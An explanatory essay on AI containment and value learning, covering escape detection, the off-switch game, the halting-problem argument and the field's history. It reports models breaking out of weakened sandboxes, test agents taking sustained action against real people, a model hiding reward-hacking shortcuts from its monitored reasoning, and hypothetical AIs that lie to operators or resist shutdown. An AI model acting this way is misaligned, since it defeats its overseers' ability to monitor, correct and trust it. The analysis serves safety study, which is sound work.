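- It supports reliable tripwires, which the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible, so that developers can repeat and study odd behaviour.
- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after a test.
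- It isolates tests from one another.

Most people probably imagine a box as a computer disconnected from the internet. Disconnecting the computer helps with the first requirement but does little for the rest. For example, the AI could still corrupt the records of its own test.

No software available in 2016 met all six requirements. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) found that every major product for isolating untrusted programs had suffered a critical vulnerability in the previous two years. They therefore proposed using several dissimilar layers, arranged so that a program must break each layer before it can attack the next one out, with detectors that alert the developers to any attempt to break through.

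Detecting failed escape attempts matters as much as blocking them. If each attempt to get through a layer of containment succeeds one time in 100, an AI that can keep trying unnoticed will eventually get through. Now suppose the layer detects half of all failed attempts, and the developers shut the AI down the first time that happens. The chance that the AI gets through before they catch it is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2 per cent. Three such layers reduce the chance to about eight in a million, if they fail independently and the developers do shut the AI down. Babcock and colleagues worried that the developers might not, because people tend to ignore or disable an alarm that seems to go off for no reason.

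### The price of a tighter box

Babcock and colleagues classified containment by what it costs the developer, and their 2017 guidelines give examples of each level.

| Level | Cost to the developer | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much trouble as adopting a software library | Firewalls, sandboxes, virtual machines |
| Medium | Noticeable loss of speed or convenience | Live outside supervision tested with drills, specialised hardware |
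| Heavy | Severe loss of speed or usefulness | A few yes-or-no answers, computing only on encrypted data |

They expected that developers who didn't think they were close to AGI would accept only light containment. Developers who knew they were close might accept medium containment, but anyone in a race who adopted heavy containment would fall behind.

Limiting an AI to 20 yes-or-no answers illustrates what heavy containment gives up. Twenty answers can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages. That is less than three characters of plain text, which is too little to argue, plead or write a program but enough to pick one item from a list of about a million. A chemist could number a million candidate drugs and learn which one the AI recommends, but the AI could not explain its choice.

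The limit restricts the number of possible messages but not the damage that the worst one could do. If one of the million candidates is a slow poison, 20 answers are enough to select it, so the chemist still has to test the recommendation independently. The limit also weakens over time if the AI can remember from one day to the next what it has already sent. Twenty answers a day for a year come to 7,300 bits, or about 900 characters of text. For a similar reason, Lampson had required a confined program to have no memory between calls.

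In *Catching Treacherous Turn*, Turchin (2021) suggested limiting how many questions people ask an AI. If each question carries a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions without one is about 90 per cent (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905). He collected more than 50 containment measures and judged that together they might well hold a human-level AI but perhaps not a superintelligence. The calculation treats every question as equally risky, which would be wrong for an AI that was waiting for an opportunity to escape. Commercial developers, rather than limiting use, sell as many answers as they can.

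In 2017 Babcock and colleagues wrote that containment "is not a long-term solution for AI safety". They wanted it for testing and developing AI with better protections, namely value learning and corrigibility. An AI with both would not need a container, but they thought developers were very unlikely to get either right on the first attempt.

Babcock and colleagues also noticed that containment and value learning can conflict. A container is stronger if the AI knows little about people, because it then has less to manipulate them with, but an AI needs to know a great deal about people to learn their values. They hoped that some selection of data might help an AI learn values without helping it much with manipulation, but they expected hiding information to become less effective. Today's large language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so their developers have largely given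 up withholding information about people from them.

### The impossibility proof

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever.

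Suppose someone has written a perfect harm-checker, Harm(R, D), which says for every program R and input D whether running R on D will harm people. Take any program T with input I, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. Run T on I.
2. When that finishes, do something that harms people.

The first step can't hurt anyone, because T has no contact with the outside world. So the new program causes harm if T stops and is harmless if T runs forever. Checking the new program with Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I, so a perfect harm-checker can't exist.

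Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and take at least one harmful action. It follows that no single procedure can correctly decide, in every case, whether to let it act.

The proof is sound, but it concerns an unusually demanding kind of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". The result depends heavily on that second condition. A controller that blocks every program it can't prove harmless will never let a harmful one through. It does not meet the definition, because it will also block some harmless programs, but that may be an acceptable trade-off.

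The proof also has little to do with intelligence, since it applies equally to phone apps. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety and are mostly right to feel confident about them. No procedure works for all programs, but people can still prove properties of particular ones, as the developers of seL4 did. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this will help with a superintelligence, because formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program and input, and a machine meant to end epidemics or poverty would need to take in the state of the whole world. They conclude that the checker's error rate can, at best, be made arbitrarily small but never zero.

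That would be a serious problem for someone who accepts the zero-attack standard. Most engineers would be happy with an arbitrarily small error rate, but nobody knows how to achieve one for an AI.

Lampson's kind of confinement also avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't depend on predicting what the program will do. If the only channel out of the box carries 20 bits, the program can't send 21, even if nobody can tell what it is computing. The proof becomes relevant again when people have to decide which answers are safe to act on. Even then, they can check a particular answer, such as a proposed drug, without a method that works for every answer an AI could give.

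### How AI systems behaved under test in 2026

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues wrote that an AI that knows it is being tested would probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property being tested for. They expected that it would probably also want to take control of the test environment and find any security flaws that would help.

AI systems have become good at finding software flaws. Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities in Anthropic's benchmark. The same skill helps people who build containers. A Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of work with its models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in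 Firefox.

The evidence on whether AI systems use such openings is more encouraging. Anthropic put its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

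Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the test is little guide to how strong a good container is. It measures whether a model will exploit a weakness that someone has left in place. The newer model did so about a twelfth as often, presumably because of changes to the model rather than to the sandbox. It isn't clear from the figures why the models did this. A model that uses someone else's password may have found the quickest way to finish its task, like the AI that exploits a bug in Super Mario Brothers.

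If Mythos 5.2 behaves well because it suspects a test and wants to pass it, its low rate of sandbox-breaking may not carry over to ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Pogorelec reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than the company's other recent models, and said that this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

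However, we also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real jobs to judge from the 96 per cent figure how well it recognises tests. If it raised the possibility in 96 per cent of tests and 90 per cent of real jobs, its suspicion would increase the odds of a test by a factor of only 96/90, or about 1.07, which would hardly help it tell the two apart. If it raised the possibility in 5 per cent of real jobs, the factor would be about 19.

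Turchin hoped that monitors could catch an AI at the moment it turned against its owners, because it must think of hiding its thoughts before it can start hiding them. Monitors now read the reasoning that models write as they work, and also check their actions. But AISI reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

Developers also loosen containment themselves when they need to get something done. Slides for the 2016 container project, also titled *The AGI Containment Problem*, predicted that developers would run all AGI experiments on networked computers for that reason. When AISI tested the hacking abilities of present-day agents, it gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people.

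The agents had reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had given them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. By October it was able to resume most of its testing.

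## What can go wrong in a system that nobody has broken into?

AISI's test agents didn't have to break out of anything to reach real people. Security controls limit what a system can reach, but a useful AI needs fairly wide limits, and it still has to choose what to do within them. The case for value learning is that much of the danger lies in those choices.

Nate Soares worked on the problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015), he recommended every available precaution, but warned that precautions other than value learning may face "superintelligent opposition" if an AI's goals are wrong. An AI with the right goals is not an opponent that has to be contained. He wrote that the other precautions exist to prevent disaster, but "it is value learning which could enable success".

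### Proving the wrong thing

In the notation of the 2015 research agenda, a system that provably meets requirements ψ under assumptions φ can still do harm if φ is false or ψ are the wrong requirements. As an example of a bad ψ, Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. Suppose the room holds 100 grams of dirt. A robot that cleans the room once scores 100 grams, and one that cleans up the same dirt 20 times scores 2,000. The second robot meets the requirement far better, with no bugs in its software and no tampering.

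Russell and colleagues would ask the robot for a clean floor instead. That stops the dumping, but a more resourceful robot might keep the floor clean by locking the family out of the room. Russell and colleagues also note that programmers often find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code. A proof checker can compare code with its specification, but it can't check the specification itself, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" or "desirable" to compare it with.

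A requirement can also be harmless while φ holds and become harmful when φ fails. "Leave no invoice overdue" is a reasonable instruction for a payment agent as long as all the suppliers' accounts work. In the first version of the wrong payment, φ became false without an attacker when one account stopped working, and the agent sent $40,000 to the wrong place by following the same instruction.

A security policy is also a specification, and it can be wrong in the same ways. But it is often easier to write, because it mostly forbids things. The firm could fit its list of approved accounts on one page. A description of everything it would want the agent to do with the money would be much longer. It would have to cover details such as which disputes to concede and which struggling suppliers to pay early, and the manager would still forget something.

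### A cure for cancer

Soares imagined asking a superintelligence to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells from the body without harming the patient. That goal includes a safety condition, but it doesn't rule out things a human researcher would know not to do even without being told, such as stealing resources, destroying much of the natural world to make room for robotic laboratories, or kidnapping people as test subjects.

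Soares agreed that a superintelligence could be clever enough to work out what its makers meant, but he argued that they would also have to build it to pursue their intentions, because a system can understand the purposes it was made for without adopting them. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable only because it led to reproduction, for example, do not conclude that contraception is wrong.

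He also explained why a badly specified goal might lead to such extreme behaviour. Suppose an outcome depends on n quantities and the goal mentions only k of them. A system that optimises hard will often push the others to extreme values, since it loses nothing by doing so and may gain a little on the k that count. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had suggested training a system to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to produce as much of it as possible. The score depends on the number of things that look happy, and takes no account of how big they are or whether they are people. Soares expected such a system to make huge numbers of cheap animatronic dolls. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

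Programmers would naturally respond by patching the goal, but each patch closes only one route, and the system takes the nearest one still open. If they require real people, the system can drug those people, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Security engineers have the same trouble with lists of forbidden inputs, but they expect it because they assume that an attacker is searching for gaps. Here the system itself searches for the gaps by optimising for its goal, without any malice.

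Much simpler programs do this too. Soares describes a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. If the researchers had run it on an abstract model containing only the features of the board they thought relevant, it would have had to produce a real oscillator. The tracks were in effect a covert channel, which the algorithm found without having any concept of one.

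### Learning goals from people

Nobody can write a rule for recognising cats in a video, but programmers can train a system to do it from labelled examples. Soares considered doing the same for values. The system would build a model of the world and learn from labelled examples how to rate the outcomes it could bring about.

Learning values from examples moves the difficulty into the examples. Soares retells a well-known story, probably more parable than history, about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program had learned to tell cloudy pictures from sunny ones. A value learner could go wrong in a similar way. If its examples are happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, they also fit the rule that happy-looking human shapes are good. To rule that out,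 someone would have to think of including an example such as a happy-looking doll with a low rating.

Soares therefore wanted the system to detect what its examples left open and ask about it. But the system might not be able to tell which gaps matter. He imagined one that asks about wind patterns in the first week and elevation in the second, and doesn't ask whether the happy-looking things need brains until long after the programmers have lost interest.

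The terms in a system's goal can also stop matching anything in its model of the world when that model changes. Suppose programmers teach a system to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The system later adopts a better model of physics, which describes matter in terms of protons, neutrons and electrons instead of atoms. Unless it can work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers called carbon, it may find no carbon anywhere and become indifferent between almost all outcomes.

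**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers goals from what people do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The inverse version, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described in 2000, starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. In Bayesian form, for a candidate reward R,

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R).

Suppose the payment agent watches its manager deal with disputed invoices. She will hold back payment 10 per cent of the time if she mainly wants an empty overdue list, and 90 per cent of the time if she wants to pay only what the firm owes. The agent starts by treating these two explanations as equally likely, then sees her hold back two payments. The second explanation is now 0.9² / 0.1² = 81 times as likely as the first.

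The agent has learned, from two observations, something the manager never thought to say. But her behaviour doesn't fully reveal what she wants. If she has never received an invoice for goods that didn't arrive, the agent has little evidence about what she would do with one. A more basic ambiguity is that all behaviour is equally good if the reward is zero everywhere, so anything a person does is consistent with wanting nothing. The method needs further assumptions to exclude such answers.

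Soares was more worried about the gap between what people observe and what is true. He imagined an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, use the resources this saved to improve the operator's life, and report that the friend is safe. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second outcome. A system that learns to produce the observations people like therefore has a reason to lie to them.

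A system may also have a reason to change what its operator wants. If its score depends on satisfying the operator, it can do well by giving the operator wishes that are easier to satisfy. Soares thought it would be hard to forbid this, because even asking a clarifying question affects the operator in some way.

### The off switch

These methods will all make mistakes, so people must be able to correct the system afterwards. Soares explained why a value learner might lack corrigibility, meaning that it might resist correction. For example, a system might currently give high ratings to a world full of happy-looking dolls. It can predict that more training would lower those ratings and so lead it to make fewer dolls. It can also predict that deleting the part of itself that learns would prevent this, which makes the deletion a good move by its current ratings.

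A security engineer would suggest locking that part of the code. Soares doubted that the lock would hold once the system could understand and modify itself. He wanted the system to rate removing its own learning process low, even when it was able to remove it. In 2015 nobody had a complete design with that property. Soares and others had tried to adjust an AI's goals so that it would accept shutdown and otherwise behave as before, but at best this made it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

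In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that gives an AI a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The usual worry is that even a robot that doesn't care about survival will resist shutdown because, in a phrase they take from Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Their robot is trying to get the best result for a particular person, but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to her. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

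Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which value it has. The last row of the table adds an attacker, discussed below.

| What the robot does | If the action is good (0.8) | If the action is bad (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks an informed person | +10 | 0 | 8 |
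| Asks, but an attacker may forge approval | +10 | −20q | 8 − 4q |

Without an attacker, asking is the best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, the advantage of asking over the next best option is

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}.

In this example, the gain over switching off is 10 × 0.8 = 8 and the gain over acting at once is 20 × 0.2 = 4, so Δ, the smaller of the two, is 4. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad, because the person's decision carries information. If she switches the robot off, that is evidence that the action would have hurt her, whereas a shutdown caused by lightning would not be evidence about the action.

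Asking helps only if the person is a fairly good judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let its passenger switch it off. Suppose the person in the numerical example judges the action correctly with probability c, whether it is good or bad. Asking is then worth 8c − 4(1 − c) = 12c − 4, which is more than 4 only if c is above two thirds.

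The robot's confidence raises that threshold. If it is 99 per cent sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9.7, and asking is better only if the person is right more than 98 per cent of the time. That is fine if the confidence is justified. But a robot that has learned the wrong values and is confident in them will calculate little benefit from asking, and this is when people most need the switch to work.

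The original paper assumed that people's mistakes follow a simple formula, becoming rarer as the stakes rise, and that the robot's beliefs have a bell-shaped distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the players don't see everything.

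### Forged approvals

In the original game, the answer the robot receives comes from the person. The attacker in the last row of the table is an addition to the example in the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. When the action is bad and the person tries to stop it, the attacker tries to replace her answer with a forged approval, and succeeds with probability q. This lowers the average value of asking by 0.2 × 20 × q = 4q, from 8 to 8 − 4q.

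The advantage over acting at once is now 4(1 − q). With q at one half, asking is worth 6. With q at 1 it is worth 4, the same as acting at once, even though the robot still wants what is best for her and is still suitably unsure what that is, and her judgement is still perfect. The whole advantage of deferring depends on authentication, the robot's ability to tell her answer from the attacker's.

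Suppose the attacker can also forge refusals, turning the person's approval of a good action into a refusal with probability r. Asking is then worth 8(1 − r) − 4q, which is better than acting at once only if 2r + q is less than 1. Even if the attacker never forges an approval, a robot that expects more than half of genuine approvals to be turned into refusals will estimate that it can serve the person better if it stops asking her. An attacker could therefore give a well-meaning robot a reason to bypass its off switch without changing its goals. A keyed code like Alice's would expose the forgeries, but it wouldn't stop someone from cutting the line.

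### People already have human values

Yampolskiy didn't think a machine would be safe even if value learning succeeded in giving it human values. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call people "trivial examples of a solution to the Value Learning Problem", since they already have human values. Yet people lie, steal and kill, and in the pair's view they usually do so as much as they can get away with. Anyone with free will can take a bribe or put their own interests before those they are supposed to serve. Deeply instilled goals don't always last, either. Many children are taught that their purpose is to serve God, and some later reason their way out of it. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker ask why a superintelligence wouldn't do the same with its fondness for people.

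They call the task of making one particular person safe the Safe Human Problem, and suggest that AI safety reduces to it. In computer science, reducing problem A to problem B means that a solution to B would also solve A, so if we could make any person safe, we could make an AI safe. But this doesn't support their pessimism, because even if nobody can make people safe, there may be an easier way to make an AI safe. Developers can put thousands of copies of a model through the same test, change the training and start again, which no employer can do with a clerk.

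"Having human values" can also mean two things. A thief has human values in the sense that he wants what people generally want, and wants it for himself. The robot in the off-switch game wants the person it serves to get what *she* wants. Unlike almost all people, it has no competing wishes of its own, so it would be hard to bribe.

So Yampolskiy's objection is weak against the robot, at least in theory. It is stronger against a system that learns its values by imitating people, because the system may copy the thief's wishes along with everyone else's. People also mostly behave decently in familiar situations, with others around to stop them. They have behaved much worse with absolute power, and there is little reason to expect better from a faithful imitation of a person.

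Even a machine that does exactly what its operators want is only as safe as they are. Soares expected very small groups to control the first superintelligent systems if those systems were aligned, and called this a moral hazard. He thought such a system should serve the interests of all humanity, and perhaps of all beings capable of reasoning and judgement. He did not know how to settle conflicts between people's preferences, or whether to count animals and people not yet born.

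One idea was to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think. Soares worried that a powerful search for arguments that change people's minds would find persuasive arguments rather than sound ones, and might even induce psychotic breakdowns. Asking people to label the sound arguments wouldn't help much, because they would also label a bad argument as sound if it was persuasive enough. Banks limit what each clerk can do alone without first settling on a theory of ethics, and the same limits make sense for people who direct a powerful AI.

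### Understanding and caring

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, could hold a sensible conversation about right and wrong, which no computer could do when Soares wrote about the cancer cure. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett took this as evidence that part of the problem was easier than MIRI had thought. He distinguished between specifying what people value and getting an AI to care about it. To specify what people value, programmers need a function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. Barnett thought GPT-4 was close to providing one, since anyone can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and usually get a reasonable answer.

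Barnett claimed that MIRI had presented it as hard both to get an AI to understand people and to get it to care. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail so badly at that kind of task. But he did not say that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand people forever, or that anyone had solved the problem of getting an AI to care.

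Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was shaping what it prefers. On this view, the complexity of human values still matters because a complicated target is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a simple one, even if the AI can already describe the target perfectly. Another participant pointed out that a very short program can phone a stranger and ask what is good. Nobody would think this solved much, the participant argued, and it wasn't obvious why consulting GPT-4 was any better.

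Others in the discussion gave more weight to the model's grasp of language. One suggested making AI systems think in text, where people can read it. Another asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 merely predicted human preferences and didn't have them, and what evidence would settle it. A third was willing to say that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would survive in much more powerful systems under much more pressure to perform.

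Barnett seems to be right about the older examples. The dolls and the flooded room depend on a gap between what people wrote and what they meant, and a system that can say what people meant closes much of that gap. A payment agent built on a recent model could probably explain why its manager wouldn't want $40,000 sent to an account number from a two-year-old email. But it could still send the money. Soares drew this distinction between knowing what was intended and acting on it in 2015, with his example of contraception.

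A system will probably come to understand more easily than it comes to care. If it has false beliefs about physics, or about suppliers, it will make bad predictions, and training will correct them. But a system with the wrong goal can predict just as well as one with the right goal. Developers also train behaviour, so they can penalise a system for acting on a bad goal, but only when they can see the behaviour. Sometimes they penalise what they see and leave the rest unchanged.

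### What training teaches by accident

AI models often find shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty for such shortcuts also reached the reasoning that a model wrote down as it worked (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). This happened in one small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

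During training, words to do with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's written reasoning, while features of the solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the rise in unmentioned shortcuts.

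If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model took about 46 of these without mentioning them, up from about 11, and mentioned the other 80, down from 89. Someone who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would have concluded that the model had improved slightly.

The robot vacuum cleaner had the same problem. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty partly measured how much the model talked about them, and the model learned to talk about them less. This could happen without any intent to conceal, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and a shortcut scored better when the model didn't mention it.

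The run was small, so the effect in a production model could be larger or smaller. But the result counts against the suggestion that people could keep an AI honest by having it think in text, because the text is useful as evidence only while nothing rewards the model for leaving things out. Cheng adds that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning, which would make it easier for them to leave things out.

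Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a coding assistant writing programs with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained only code, but when the researchers asked the model selected open-ended questions unrelated to programming, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned by their standards. These included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

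In another version of the experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The flawed programs were the same, but the model trained on them did not start giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions. So the flaws in the code alone can't have caused the change. The model that did change seems to have learned something about why a person would write such code without being asked, and to have applied it well beyond programming.

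This is a more serious version of the problem with the tank photographs. The examples were consistent with both "write insecure code" and "act against the person you are talking to", and the model didn't learn only the narrower lesson. The same tendency might help developers if good behaviour in one area also spreads to others. But it makes problems harder to anticipate for a firm that relies on security tools, because a code scanner could catch the flawed programs but not harmful advice about a marriage.

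## Why did research turn to values?

By the early 2020s value learning dominated AI safety research, and containment was a small topic. The dates don't support the view that the field began with security and later switched to values.

### Security never led

Both ideas are older than the field of AI safety. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Burden et al. quote him along with a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who feared human extinction if runaway machine intelligence could not be "prevented or confined". Good and Vinge were speculating rather than setting out research plans.

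Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build safe advanced AI, and in 2001 he published a framework for "Friendly AI", meaning AI that is on the whole benevolent. Such an AI's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would treat its current idea of friendliness as provisional, to be revised with experience. In 2004 he proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agreed.

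| Year | Goals and behaviour | Containment and security |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Friendly AI | – |
| 2002 | – | AI-box role-plays |
| 2004 | Coherent Extrapolated Volition | – |
| 2010–12 | – | Yampolskiy's safety engineering and confinement protocol |
| 2015 | Value learning in the shared research priorities | Security in the same priorities |
| 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*; the off-switch game | *The AGI Containment Problem* |
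| 2017 | First large experiments in preference training | Containment guidelines |
| 2022 | InstructGPT and ChatGPT | – |

So value learning had a nine-year start on Yampolskiy's programme. Even the entries on the security side lean towards values. Yudkowsky played the AI-box games to show that containers would fail, and Yampolskiy and Fox thought safety depended mainly on the AI's goals. The 2015 priorities listed security as one of four problems but treated containers as a fallback. Security was already a minority strand, so the question is why it stayed small while the field grew.

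This is true only of people who called their work AI safety. Computer-security researchers kept studying how outsiders could fool or corrupt machine-learning systems, mostly under the name "adversarial machine learning" and at their own conferences. But they seldom worked on protecting people from the systems themselves.

### The first line of defence

Yudkowsky argued that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone or defeat its safety measures, with containers and monitors as backup. An AI that wants to escape will use the computing power its developers pay for to search for a way out, and developers who rely on the container are hoping that the search finds nothing.

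He proposed a check on designs called the Omni Test. A design passes if the AI would still be safe after suddenly becoming all-knowing and all-powerful. If it fails, its safety depends on limits to what the AI knows or can do. A payment agent that wants to pay suppliers what the firm owes them would probably still do so with access to every bank in the world. An agent that wants the money for itself, and is stopped only by a list of approved accounts, would fail the test.

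Yudkowsky treated this as close to a forecast. In his default scenario, which Burden et al. quote, the first self-improving AI has at least the potential for "nearly absolute physical power over our world".

One objection to the Omni Test is that hardly any human would pass it, yet banks can trust people to work for them. A system that fails the test may also be safe at its present level of ability. The test is more useful as a warning to developers who don't know how capable their system is or how fast that will change.

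The argument favours work on values more strongly when containers are less likely to hold. If a disaster requires both bad goals and a failed container, its probability is (1 − g)(1 − c), where g is the probability that the AI's goals are good and c is the probability that the container holds when they are bad. If g is 50 per cent and c is 10 per cent, as it might be for a superintelligence, raising g by one percentage point cuts the chance of disaster by 0.9 points, while raising c by one point cuts it by 0.5. For a weaker system, c might be 90 per cent, and the same improvements would cut the chance by 0.1 and 0.5 points respectively. If both improvements are equally hard, people who worry about superintelligence should work on goals first, and people who worry about weaker systems should start with the container.

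The argument certainly moved some people. Soares gave much the same reason for value learning in 2015. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace the field's early focus on alignment to Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk. (This comes from their review of earlier literature, not from their survey of 93 researchers.)

This argument is a weaker explanation for everyone else's turn to values. It had been available for more than a decade before the field grew, so it can't explain the timing. It also implies that containment is the weaker defence but still has some value, so researchers who followed it closely would still have put some effort into containment. And many of the machine-learning researchers who arrived around 2016 did not start from superintelligence.

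### Cost and timing

Babcock and colleagues found that strong containers make an AI less useful. At least one leading researcher, Christiano, gave the expense of human control as a reason for his choice of problem. In his 2015 grant summary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, he accepted that human control could ensure that every decision reflects what an operator wants. But he expected such control to become "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improved. He proposed to study systems that do what the operator would have done if asked, without asking each time.

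Christiano was writing about human approval, but the same trade-off applies to sealed computers. The designers of AI containers had no answer to it either, and conceded in 2017 that containment was not a long-term solution.

Still, cost better explains why companies didn't use strong containers than why academics didn't study them. Researchers don't lose sales when a container slows down a product, and a useful tool that is too expensive to adopt is often a good subject for research. Developers routinely used light containers, which were cheap, but regarded sandboxing as ordinary software engineering, so the work didn't count as AI safety.

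Timing probably mattered more. In 2016 the most impressive AI systems played Go and Atari games, and none of them could have persuaded a human gatekeeper to let it out. A container for a Go program would have been much like a container for any other program.

The lack of capable AI held back value learning less than containment, because value learning could be scaled down to fit the systems available in 2016. None of those systems could understand human values, but a simulated robot could still learn which of two movements a person preferred, and researchers could use the experiment to study how machines learn from people. Containment scaled down in the same way is ordinary software security, which already had its own profession.

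This is an inference, since people seldom write papers about why they didn't work on something. But it implies that interest in restricting AI should have returned once there were capable agents to restrict, and it did, under the revived name "AI control".

### Problems that were ready for experiments

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did a great deal to turn the subject into something machine-learning researchers could work on. Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, and that one didn't need superintelligence to discuss accidents productively. They chose problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and they illustrated them with an office cleaning robot:

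- **Side effects:** it knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route.
- **Reward hacking:** it disables its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** it must treat stray phones differently from sweet wrappers, but can't keep asking people what they have lost.
- **Safe exploration:** it tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** it uses office habits on a factory floor.

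Each problem came with proposals for experiments, and none involved someone attacking the robot. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported research on security, but they listed it under related problems, next to privacy and fairness. They also set aside abuse, in which the AI's owner uses it to commit crimes. They admired the formal verification of an aircraft collision-avoidance system but noted that such proofs were often not feasible for modern machine learning.

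Some security ideas returned as training objectives. One proposal was to penalise a robot for gaining influence it doesn't need. A cleaning robot should prefer not to carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. This is very close to least privilege, except that it relies on the robot's preferences rather than an external restriction such as a locked door.

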